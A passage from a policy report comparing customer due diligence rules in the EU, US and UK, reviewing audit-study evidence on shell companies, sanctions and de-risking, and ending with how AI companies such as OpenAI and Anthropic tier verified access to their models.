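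### AMLA's technical standards

The regulation leaves the details of each level to technical standards from AMLA. The relevant article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 Regulatory technical standards* (2024), gave AMLA until 10 July 2026 to submit its drafts to the European Commission. AMLA completed its final report on 30 September, almost twelve weeks late.

The February consultation draft set minimum requirements for simplified due diligence. Springlex's *Article 20 Minimum requirement for customer identification in situations of low risk* (2026) requires at least a person's full name, date and place of birth, and nationalities. Springlex's *Article 21 Minimum requirements for the identification and verification of beneficial owner* (2026) allows a firm to identify a company's beneficial owner by consulting just one source from a list. Springlex's *Article 24 Minimum information to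 identify the purpose and intended nature* (2026) still requires the firm to take some steps to understand how the customer intends to use the product, though these can be lighter where the risk is low.

At the standard level, the final text specifies which identity data firms must collect and in what format, as Díaz Santos reports. Electronic identification becomes the normal method for customers who apply remotely. A firm may use another method, such as a video call, only if it can justify why it could not verify the customer electronically. Firms must also apply the new standard to existing customers, but can start with the riskier ones.

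The rules for enhanced due diligence give banks more choice. If a bank wants to know the reasons for a transaction, the draft in Springlex's *Article 28 Information on the reasons for the intended or performed transactions* (2026) requires "one or more" items from a list. Under AMLA's draft list of evidence for source of wealth, one kind of document may also be enough. The standards are therefore strictest about identity, where customers differ least, and more flexible about questions that depend on a customer's history.

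Banks objected to some of the fixed data requirements. The European Banking Federation asked for a more pragmatic approach to place of birth and multiple nationalities, and for less repeated verification of people a bank has already identified (EBF, 2026). Its objection about place of birth is reasonable, because some official identity documents do not include it. AMLA acknowledged this in its February draft but told firms to find the information elsewhere. It did accept that verifying one nationality is enough if a customer declares several in good faith.

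The draft treated refugees and homeless people similarly. A firm may accept weaker documents than a passport, but the regulation still requires it to collect all the listed information. This is workable for a refugee who knows where she was born and has a residence permit, but harder for someone whose papers contradict each other.

Simplified checks caused a sharper dispute. Under the regulation, AMLA was to specify further simplified measures, but in February it proposed none. AMLA argued that the regulation already listed the useful ones and that adding more would have created exemptions, which it had no power to do. SIFA, the Swedish Investment Fund Association, called this reading of the mandate overly restrictive and said that some of the proposed rules could not work in asset management. AMLA was right that lighter checks must still cover every part of standard due diligence. But fund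 managers and banks see different things about their customers, so it is surprising that AMLA found nothing to add for any particular sector.

The standards don't bind anyone yet. The Commission must adopt them, the European Parliament and the Council can object, and the EU must publish them in its Official Journal. AMLA has proposed that they apply six months after they enter into force. To apply on the same day as the regulation, they would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027, which looks unlikely. If the Commission took three months from the start of October, and the Parliament and the Council took three more to consider objections, the standards would apply in October 2027 at the earliest. Firms would then have to follow the regulation for about three months without binding details on each level. Football agents and professional clubs, which the regulation brings under these rules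 for the first time, have until 10 July 2029.

### The American programme duty

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. After the September 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act required financial institutions to have anti-money-laundering programmes and required the Treasury to write rules on identifying customers.

Those identification rules, which date from 2003, require a bank to obtain a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening the account. The bank must then verify enough of this information, within a reasonable time, to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It decides which documents or databases are good enough and describes its choice in a written programme.

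FinCEN's 2016 due diligence rule added a requirement to identify beneficial owners, and firms had to comply from May 2018. It applies to banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and certain firms that trade futures. A company that opens an account must name everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. A company therefore has to name at most five people, because no more than four can each own 25%.

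The rule is easy to apply, but it can miss people with power over the company. The coffee company would name Anna, Boris and Clara as owners and could choose its managing director as the fifth name. David would not appear in the bank's file, even though he can dismiss the managing director. The bank must verify the identities of the people the company names, but it may generally accept the company's word that they are the owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this.

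No US federal statute sorts customers into simplified, standard and enhanced due diligence. The PATRIOT Act uses the term "enhanced due diligence" for accounts that certain foreign banks hold with American ones, and a separate rule covers the private banking accounts of rich foreigners. For everyone else, the 2016 rule requires the bank to understand the nature and purpose of the relationship to develop a customer risk profile. Most banks then create their own categories, often called low, medium and high risk.

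The ownership rule does not apply to some customers, including companies listed on the main American stock exchanges and many regulated financial institutions. In the FATF's terms, this is an exemption rather than simplified due diligence.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

American regulators changed or proposed to change several parts of this system in 2026, and news reports do not always make clear which changes are already law.

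| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from asking for beneficial owners at every new account | February | In force |
| New rule on anti-money-laundering programmes | April, with a matching Federal Reserve proposal in July | Proposed |
| End of ownership reporting by American companies | 14 August | In force |
| Revision of the 2016 due diligence rule | 17 November | Proposed, with comments due by 19 January 2027 |

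The April proposal would change how regulators judge a programme. According to the Federal Register notice, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), people in the field often call customer due diligence the "fifth pillar" of such programmes. The proposal has four pillars: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, and staff training. Ongoing due diligence would become part of internal policies and controls, so firms that have the duty now would keep it.

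More importantly, FinCEN proposes to distinguish between establishing a programme and maintaining it. If a bank's policy does not cover customers who deposit a lot of cash, the fault is in the programme's design. If the policy requires closer monitoring of these customers but a branch overlooks one cafe, the fault is in the programme's operation. Examiners have sometimes treated these faults alike, and the proposal is meant to stop them from citing a single oversight as proof that the whole programme is bad.

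The design would have to be "reasonable". Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* quotes FinCEN's view that this standard gives firms flexibility in how they comply. FinCEN's example of a firm exceeding that flexibility is one whose own testing shows that a new type of customer is high risk, but which does not revise its controls.

The August rule concerns companies, not banks. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, most small companies were to report their beneficial owners to a FinCEN database. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that the rule permanently exempts companies formed in the United States. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, and they need to list only their non-American owners. FinCEN had already exempted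 US companies through an interim rule in March 2025, so the August rule mainly made that exemption permanent.

American banks must still ask their company customers who owns them, but they have lost a possible independent source for checking the answer. For most American companies, they will continue to rely on what the customer says. In the EU and Britain, companies must report their owners to a register, and firms that find a discrepancy between the register and what a customer tells them generally have to report it. Even if nobody has checked the register, a company that lies about its owners has to give the same false account to both the register and the firm to avoid a discrepancy.

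The November proposal would make the February relief permanent. Since 2018, firms have had to collect information to verify the owners of business customers, and this part of the proposal would make them do it less often. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026) reports that firms "would have to collect information" for this purpose, which wrongly implies that the requirement is new.

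Two other parts of the proposal would add to the checks. Banks identifying a beneficial owner could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. Both changes follow an executive order by President Trump.

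These changes have a weaker connection to money laundering. An owner who lied about his identity is a serious warning sign, and immigration records might expose the lie. But WilmerHale notes that the executive order also emphasises the risks of lending to people who may not lawfully work. Lenders have reason to care because such borrowers could lose their income, but that risk has little to do with whether their money comes from crime. The law firm advises banks to proceed carefully, since Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine why they asked and whether the answers went to immigration officers.

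### The British Regulations

Britain's main rules are the Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds (Information on the Payer) Regulations 2017. They put the EU's 2015 directive into British law, and Britain kept them when it left the EU. It can now amend them without following the EU's new regulation.

The UK's 2017 Regulations use the FATF's three levels more explicitly than American law does. Regulation 28 sets out the standard measures. Regulation 37 lets a firm adjust the extent, timing or type of those measures if it determines that the risk is low, but the firm must still monitor enough to detect anything unusual. Regulation 33 requires enhanced due diligence in specified cases, such as those involving politically exposed persons or certain listed countries, and in any other higher-risk case.

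A less familiar trigger for enhanced checks is when a customer has given the firm false or stolen identity documents and the firm plans to keep dealing with him. The law allows this, and the customer may, for example, have fled persecution on a false passport and later obtained genuine papers. Enhanced checks let a bank serve him without ignoring the false passport.

The amendments of 30 June 2026 limited the countries for which enhanced due diligence is compulsory to those on the FATF's black list. The Treasury's draft of September 2025 also proposed narrowing the rule on complex transactions. The existing text required enhanced due diligence for any transaction that was "complex or unusually large", and the draft changed "complex" to "unusually complex". Read literally, the old wording would have required a bank that arranges loans from a dozen lenders every week to apply enhanced measures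 to almost every deal, because complicated contracts are its normal business. The draft also converted the thresholds from euros to sterling.

British firms get much of the missing detail from Treasury-approved guidance that trade and professional bodies write for their own sectors. The Treasury refers firms to this guidance on how to meet their duties under regulation 33. The guidance isn't law, but a court or supervisor deciding whether a firm broke the Regulations must consider whether the firm followed it. A bank can therefore depart from the guidance, but it will want to record a good reason.

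### How the form of the law affects firms

A list of duties makes omissions easy to find. A German supervisor will be able to check Freya's file against the EU list and see that her place of birth is missing, while a bank in Ohio never had to ask for it. Staff can also learn a list quickly, software can block account opening until every field is filled, and customers get similar questions at every bank.

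The disadvantage is that small omissions add up. Suppose a file needs 20 items, and each is present 99% of the time, independently of the others. Only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of files are then complete, so nearly one in five has a fault, even at a bank that knows its customers well. The bank has a strong reason to spend its compliance budget on filling empty fields, because a supervisor can count them, and less reason to pay an analyst to spend a day on one odd invoice.

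A completed field may also contain nothing useful, such as the "from business" that the FSA found under source of wealth. A list can make a bank ask where a customer's wealth came from, but a person with some judgement has to recognise that "from business" doesn't answer the question.

Under a general duty, an American bank can drop questions that produce no useful information and put the effort elsewhere. However, it does not know in advance whether an examiner will find its programme reasonable. The penalties can be large. Morrison Foerster reports that FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services USD 125 million in August 2026, after an earlier case in which the firm paid USD 14.5 million. A cautious bank therefore studies the manual that federal examiners use, copies what other banks do, and writes down its reasons for everything. It can end up with a checklist that no legislature wrote but that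 is as long as the European one.

This uncertainty also affects what banks tell their customers. In September 2026 five American agencies issued a joint statement reassuring banks that they may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, and may say that an account restriction relates to suspected fraud, provided they don't reveal a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster, the statement didn't change any legal requirements. Some banks had presumably been telling customers less than the law allowed.

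Louis Kaplow, an American lawyer and economist, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that detailed rules cost more to write than general standards but less to apply, so rules make most sense for situations that recur often. Banks verify identities millions of times a year in much the same way, which favours a fixed list of documents. Two customers' fortunes rarely have the same history, so a fixed list for source of wealth would be too strict for some customers and too lenient for others. An AI company could likewise fix in advance what identity data it needs, but would have to use judgement to decide whether a research project justifies access to a stronger model.

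The April proposal would give American banks more room to use such judgement, because an isolated mistake would be less likely to bring a penalty. Whether they use it will depend on the examiners. If examiners criticise a bank in writing for dropping a pointless question, the bank will put the question back, and its competitors will probably hear about it.

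## Evidence on whether risk-based due diligence reduces illicit finance

Risk-based due diligence's success depends on whether firms carry out the checks, whether they check riskier customers more closely, and whether crime falls as a result. A bank could ask every customer for a passport but still check an arms broker no more closely than a pensioner. Even if it did check the broker more closely, the broker might move to another bank. Researchers have run experiments on the first two questions, but have had to rely on rough estimates and comparisons between countries for the third.

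### 7,466 requests for a shell company

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and wrote to 3,773 company formation firms in 182 countries to ask for a shell company, which has no real business of its own but can hold a bank account. They wanted to know whether the firms would ask for proof of identity, because a shell company is most useful to a launderer if nobody can trace it to its beneficial owner. Unlike a bank whose files are under review by a regulator, the firms did not know they were being tested.

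Researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names. Each consultant wanted a company to reduce tax, limit liability and keep his business confidential. The researchers varied other details at random, so systematic differences in the replies can be attributed to those details rather than to the kind of firm that received each email.

In the baseline email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions cited the FATF's rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

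In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. The first figure includes firms that asked for an ordinary scan of a passport, because the researchers counted only certified copies as proper. The second figure is therefore a better measure of how easily a criminal could stay anonymous.

The table shows the answers in the international sample, as shares of all emails sent.

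| Answer | Low-risk consultant | Signs of corruption | Signs of terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refusal | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Offer, with certified identification required | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Offer, with weaker identification required | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Offer, with no identification required | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

Signs of corruption made almost no difference to the share of firms that offered an anonymous company. Signs of terrorism reduced that share, but a consultant with that profile would still get an offer after writing to 18.5 firms on average, few enough to email in an afternoon. The low-risk consultant would need to write to 11.5.

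The researchers were particularly worried that fewer firms demanded certified documents when they saw signs of corruption. However, this was mostly because more firms didn't reply at all. Among those that did, risk made little difference to what they asked for, with 34% asking the low-risk consultant for certified documents, 33% asking the one with signs of corruption, and 37% asking the one with signs of terrorism.

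Most of the non-replies had nothing to do with risk. Among international firms that had not answered any earlier email, 91% also ignored a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. But the researchers assigned the emails at random, so the signals must have caused the extra non-replies in the terrorism column. The reply rate fell from 55% to 42%, which means roughly one in four firms that would have answered the low-risk consultant ignored the riskier one. The experiment cannot show whether these firms were worried about terrorist financing or just didn't want an Arab or Muslim customer.

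Citing the FATF's rules made no clear difference. But in a separate sample of American firms, mentioning that the US tax authority enforced disclosure rules reduced offers of anonymous companies from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails. Firms apparently cared more about an authority that could punish them directly.

The evidence that customers can buy anonymity is weaker than the researchers suggest. When a consultant offered extra money, the share of firms demanding certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. But the share asking for no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though this change was not statistically significant.

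Anonymous companies were hardest to get from firms in tax havens. A customer would have to approach about 25 of these firms to get one, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Only ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification, but the United States did not regulate these firms, so their answers mainly reflect a gap in American law, not widespread law-breaking. That gap remains, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that the 2025 exemption of American companies from ownership reporting may perpetuate the risks from shell companies.

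The researchers also stopped before buying anything. Some firms that asked for no documents by email might have demanded them before registering the company, so the experiment may overstate how easily a buyer could complete the purchase without them.

### A second round ten years later

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the first round with a repeat in 2020 and 2021. Between the two rounds, the FATF revised its standard and many countries tightened their rules on beneficial ownership.

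The share of emails that led to an offer requiring no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, which may mean that some firms had become more careful. The two rounds also used different lists of firms, and some companies had left the business, including Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that matters got worse, but it is hard to reconcile with a large improvement.

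The same paper compared results from the first round with an index of each jurisdiction's laws in 2010. Firms tended to comply more where the law was stricter, but the index explained only about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. Other differences, such as how strictly authorities enforce the law, could account for much of the rest, but the analysis cannot separate them.

### The same test on banks

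Banks might carry out due diligence better than company-formation firms, which are often small and lightly regulated. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested this by legally incorporating shell companies with different risk profiles and asking banks around the world to open accounts for them.

*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft, reports that the researchers sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and received replies to 22.7% of them. The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Others came from the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles, two offshore centres, or from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which rank poorly for corruption. The researchers used a trust and a planned company in Pakistan to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. In some emails, the sender also insisted that the owner's identity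 stay secret.

Banks ignored or refused the Pakistani and secretive customers more often, but they did not demand more identification from them. Most of the other risk signals had little effect. It also did not matter whether the customer claimed a turnover of USD 500,000 or USD 30 million, so greed does not explain the result well. The researchers think that banks follow fixed routines, in which an employee sends the usual list of documents or turns the customer away. In a survey before the results were known, 116 scholars had predicted much larger differences between high-risk and low-risk companies.

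About a third of the banks' replies that asked for further identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), so a launderer could have sent an employee's passport.

The experiment is better evidence on the first question than on the second. Banks must identify a company's beneficial owner whatever the risk, so if every bank followed the rules, the experiment would find no difference in how often they asked. Additional work, such as establishing the source of wealth, should vary with risk, but a bank might do it only after receiving an application. The emails could not measure this later stage, but the FSA's and FCA's file reviews could, and they also found firms that treated high-risk and low-risk customers much the same.

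The method would also work outside banking. An AI company could have strangers submit applications that differ in only one risk factor and see whether its staff ask different questions.

### Sanctioned Russians before and after the invasion of Ukraine

A list of banned names should be easier to apply than a risk assessment, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) tested whether firms apply one in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*. They again emailed company-formation firms, law firms and accountants to ask for a shell company or a bank account. The emails used the names of six Russian officials under sanctions for their part in the case of Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian lawyer who died in custody in 2009. Only the middle initials were changed, and a simple internet search would have revealed the sanctions.

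The researchers sent the first emails in 2019 and 2020 and repeated the test in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

| Where and when | No reply: ordinary name | No reply: sanctioned name | Offer without identification: ordinary name | Offer without identification: sanctioned name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with Magnitsky sanctions, 2019–20 | 75.6% | 77.5% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
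| Countries with Magnitsky sanctions, 2022 | 68.1% | 84.5% | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| Other countries, 2019–20 | 62.8% | 64.0% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Other countries, 2022 | 63.0% | 77.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

Before the invasion, a sanctioned name made no significant difference to how firms responded, even where the law required them to turn these men away. In 2022 many more firms ignored them, although the relevant sanctions laws had not changed. This also happened in countries without such laws, which suggests that the war mattered more than the law. The laws may still have helped, because the change was generally larger in countries that had them.

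The small sample makes the first result less certain. In countries with sanctions, the researchers sent only 236 emails under sanctioned names before the invasion, and ten led to an offer without identification. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but it would probably show the large effect that a working ban should produce.

Firms again reacted mainly by not replying. In the countries with sanctions, 21% of the firms that replied to a sanctioned name in 2022 asked for no identification, compared with 23% of those that replied to an ordinary name. UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that a sanctioned official needed an average of 14 emails to get an anonymous company in 2020 and about twice as many in 2022, which is still a minor inconvenience.

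### FATF's own ratings

The FATF's assessors rate countries on eleven effectiveness outcomes. One is how well banks and other firms apply preventive measures, including customer due diligence and reporting suspicious transactions. The possible ratings are high, substantial, moderate and low. A moderate rating means the country needs major improvements.

A 2022 FATF report found that 97% of the 120 jurisdictions assessed by then rated moderate or low on preventive measures. It also found that countries had satisfactorily put about 76% of the Recommendations into law. Findley and colleagues note that in 2019 David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. He complained that banks ticked boxes instead of assessing risk.

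These ratings cover far more than the experiments, since assessors can interview staff and ask supervisors for evidence about existing customers. But one rating covers a country's banks, casinos, lawyers and estate agents together, so careless estate agents can lower the rating of a country whose banks do well. Assessors also judge whether firms take the right measures, not whether those measures deter criminals. Lewis's phrase should be read as a criticism of how countries perform against a demanding standard, not as a claim that banks never stop launderers.

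### How much criminal money the authorities seize

Officials disagree about what anti-money laundering policy should achieve. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors across the EU about its goal. Some wanted to reduce laundering, others to reduce crime in general or confiscate criminals' assets, and some simply to comply with the FATF Recommendations. A country can comply with the Recommendations without affecting crime.

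Confiscation is the easiest outcome to measure. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, the United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities intercepted about 0.2% of criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries froze about 2.2% of criminal profits and confiscated about 1.1%. The lowest estimate is in *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020), which puts the policy's effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%.

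In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol compares the roughly USD 3 billion recovered each year with an estimated USD 3 trillion in criminal funds and more than USD 300 billion in compliance costs. On these figures, compliance costs are over a hundred times the amount recovered. Pol concludes that the policy may burden honest businesses more than criminals.

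Pol concedes that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive". The criminal total is particularly uncertain because criminals don't report their earnings. Still, the conclusion that the authorities recover very little would hold even if the estimates were far off. If criminals earned only USD 1 trillion and the authorities recovered USD 9 billion, the share would be just 0.9%.

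Seizures do not measure deterrence, so a low seizure rate does not show that due diligence has almost no effect on crime. If the checks deterred everyone, the police would have nothing to seize. Suppose criminals in one country earn EUR 100 million a year and the police seize EUR 1 million. New checks then make schemes worth EUR 40 million too risky to attempt, while the police seize the same amount as before. Criminal earnings have fallen by 40%, but the seizure rate has only risen from 1% to 1.7%.

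Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, make this objection to seizure figures and add that controls can force criminals to use more complex and costly methods. The objection is correct, but it only shows that deterrence is possible. If due diligence made laundering much harder, we would expect launderers to charge more. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, but they did find evidence that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises. This fits the American figures, which show that investigators often search suspicion reports but start relatively few cases from them.

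The policy may deter crime despite the lack of evidence, since the prices launderers charge are also hard to observe. But after more than three decades, its defenders should be able to offer more than that possibility.

### Comparisons around a change in the rules

Countries with strong controls tend to be rich and have less crime, so comparing them with other countries reveals little about what the controls achieve. Fracassi and colleagues instead used the timing of mutual evaluations, inspections whose order the FATF largely fixes in advance. More than 85% of countries' improvement in compliance comes in the three years after an evaluation report. The researchers compared each evaluated country with five similar countries not under evaluation, from two years before the report to four years after it.

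| Outcome | Estimated effect of an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Money laundering cases detected | Up 31% |
| Corruption, bribery and fraud cases | No measurable change |
| Drug prices, overdoses and drug treatment | No measurable change |
| Human trafficking cases and victims | No measurable change |
| Cross-border trade | Down 3.7% |
| Foreign direct investment | Up 8.1% |

The 31% rise in laundering cases may have occurred because banks noticed more, or because police and prosecutors worked harder while the FATF was watching. Laundering itself almost certainly did not rise by 31%. The other crime figures are also ambiguous, because better controls may prevent some crimes while exposing others. For example, if a country prevents 50 frauds and detects 50 that it would previously have missed, its statistics do not change.

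Drug prices and overdoses are more informative because they depend less on what banks report. If the controls had seriously disrupted the drug trade, drugs might have become scarcer and more expensive. The study found no sign of this, but four years may be too short to show an effect, and the data are noisy. A dealer can also keep selling drugs at home and launder the money abroad, so better controls in one country may only move the laundering.

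The study also evaluates the FATF standards as a whole, from criminal law to international cooperation, so it cannot isolate the effect of customer due diligence, let alone the effect of choosing between its three levels.

Studies of single countries look more directly at the effects on banks. Fracassi and colleagues cite Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2020), who found that stricter enforcement in Colombia reduced criminals' bank deposits. This is some of the best evidence that controls can keep dirty money out of banks. But the criminals may have switched to cash or other businesses, so it doesn't show that they committed fewer crimes. The change also hurt honest borrowers, because banks that lost deposits lent less to unrelated businesses.

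### What the checks cost

Much of the data on compliance costs comes from companies that profit from high figures. For example, the estimate of USD 200 billion to 400 billion a year that Fracassi and colleagues use comes from a 2023 Forrester Consulting study commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports that Nazzari and Reuter, who have no such financial interest, also put the global cost "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars", though this is an informed judgement rather than a precise count.

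Figures for individual banks are more reliable but cover far fewer firms. The GAO studied 11 American banks in 2020 and found that anti-money-laundering compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Small banks have fewer customers to spread the cost of software and specialist staff over. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry, and the figures include reporting suspicious activity and keeping records as well as due diligence.

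Pol's hundred-to-one ratio also leaves out any crime that the checks prevent. If compliance costs USD 300 billion and criminals earn USD 3 trillion, the policy would break even by preventing a tenth of that crime, assuming each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm. If each dollar does three dollars of harm, preventing a thirtieth would be enough. Nobody knows whether the policy prevents either amount. This calculation also ignores the time customers spend collecting documents and the harm to those who lose their accounts.

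### Banks that drop whole classes of customer

The banks in the experiment tended to turn risky customers away rather than check them more closely. De-risking applies the same response to whole classes of customers. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia, where many families depended on money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction that November and later agreed a transition period with the bank.

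Such a decision can make commercial sense even if the bank thinks most of these firms are honest. Suppose a small remittance firm pays EUR 4,000 a year in fees, but enhanced due diligence on it costs EUR 10,000 a year. The bank loses EUR 6,000 a year by keeping it, before counting the risk of a fine. The FATF objects to de-risking, but that does not reduce the bank's loss.

In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of the money transfer firms that responded said they no longer had access to banking services. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, found that about two thirds of US charities working abroad had banking problems. Slow transfers were the most common complaint, and only about 6% had lost an account. Both surveys may overstate how common these difficulties were, because firms and charities with problems are more likely to respond. The surveys also can't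 establish how many of the difficulties the FATF's rules caused, because respondents may not know whether their bank acted because of due diligence rules, sanctions or low profits.

This can affect whole countries too. Nazzari and Reuter describe how banks cut ties with some low-income countries to reduce risk, and Global Anticorruption Blog gives the example of South Sudan, which struggles to get international finance because it cannot meet the FATF's standards. By contrast, Fracassi and colleagues find that foreign investment rises after an evaluation, but an average across many countries can hide heavy losses in the poorest. When a remittance firm loses its bank, some of its customers will send money home through couriers or informal brokers instead.

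## How AI companies check customers before granting wider access

There is no international standard for when AI companies should check customers, so each company sets its own rules. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their checks through trusted access programmes, which give checked customers stronger models or fewer refusals. Customers outside these programmes can often use the companies' other models without an identity check. Both companies change their rules frequently, and the rules below applied at the start of December 2026.

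### Counterparts to the four banking triggers

Each of the four events that require due diligence at a bank has a rough equivalent for an AI account, but AI companies don't always check the customer when one occurs.

Opening an account with an AI company is the closest match to starting a business relationship under FATF standards. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company only "occasionally" asks users for more information, such as a copy of a government ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases" of its Claude models. A student who opens a bank account with EUR 20 must identify herself, but she can usually pay for a month's access to an AI model without showing any identity document.

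Usage limits, like the threshold for occasional transactions, depend on quantity, but a customer who reaches a usage limit usually just pays more. On two of the subscriptions covered in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, customers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the Mythos and Fable models, then buy credits or switch to another model. Anthropic describes no new identity check at that point. Researchers who want much more can apply for up to USD 50,000 in credits per project, and Anthropic verifies that anyone who registers for its science team plan is a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent. These checks establish eligibility for support and don't assess the risk that a customer might cause harm.

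A misuse flag corresponds to a bank's suspicion of a customer. When OpenAI's software flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, it may block the request or send it to another model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the user is then invited to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. Anthropic also suggests its own programme to security professionals whose work it has blocked. A bank normally has to identify a customer it suspects, whereas these users can ignore the invitation and keep their ordinary accounts.

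SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, from 8 July, Anthropic could ask for a passport or driving licence from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. A spokesman described this as a way for them to appeal. The document can show that the user is a real adult, but not that the flagged request was innocent. When a bank questions a customer's foreign transfers, it asks what the money is for, which is more useful than checking their passport again.

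OpenAI has required new checks when there was doubt about an identity already given. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts in its cybersecurity programme and told the users to apply again. Individuals must also repeat the identity check if they lose access because they switched off the required login security. This makes sense because someone else could have taken over the account in the meantime. Anthropic mentions "routine platform integrity checks" but does not explain what prompts them.

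### OpenAI's three levels for cybersecurity

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is called Daybreak, and OpenAI describes three levels of access: standard, Blue and Red. "Standard" here means the ordinary safeguards for customers without Daybreak approval, not standard due diligence.

Blue is for defensive work, such as studying malicious software or testing whether a fix has closed a security hole. Red is for authorised attacks that look for weaknesses, and for research on exploits, the programs that take advantage of those weaknesses.

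OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August. Blue removed the separate software that screened requests before the model could complete them, but the model itself had also learned to refuse some requests. Red added models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialist model available only with Red, completed 95.0%.

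Blue therefore made almost no difference for the most dangerous work. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with routine defence, which is what most applicants want it for.

At the end of November, the level a customer needed also depended on the model:

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
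| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The first three rows show a capability-based trigger, which raises the level of checks because of what the model can do, whoever the customer is. A hospital's security team that uses GPT-6 Sol to study malicious software can get fewer refusals with Blue. For the same help from GPT-6.2 Sol, it needs Red, although neither the hospital nor its purpose has changed.

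This is hardest on people who work alone. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who wants fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Sol cannot get them by agreeing to stricter checks. A few individuals have Red as an exception, but OpenAI does not accept applications from individuals for it. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue users fewer refusals on Astra, so this gap may be temporary.

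### How OpenAI checks Daybreak applicants

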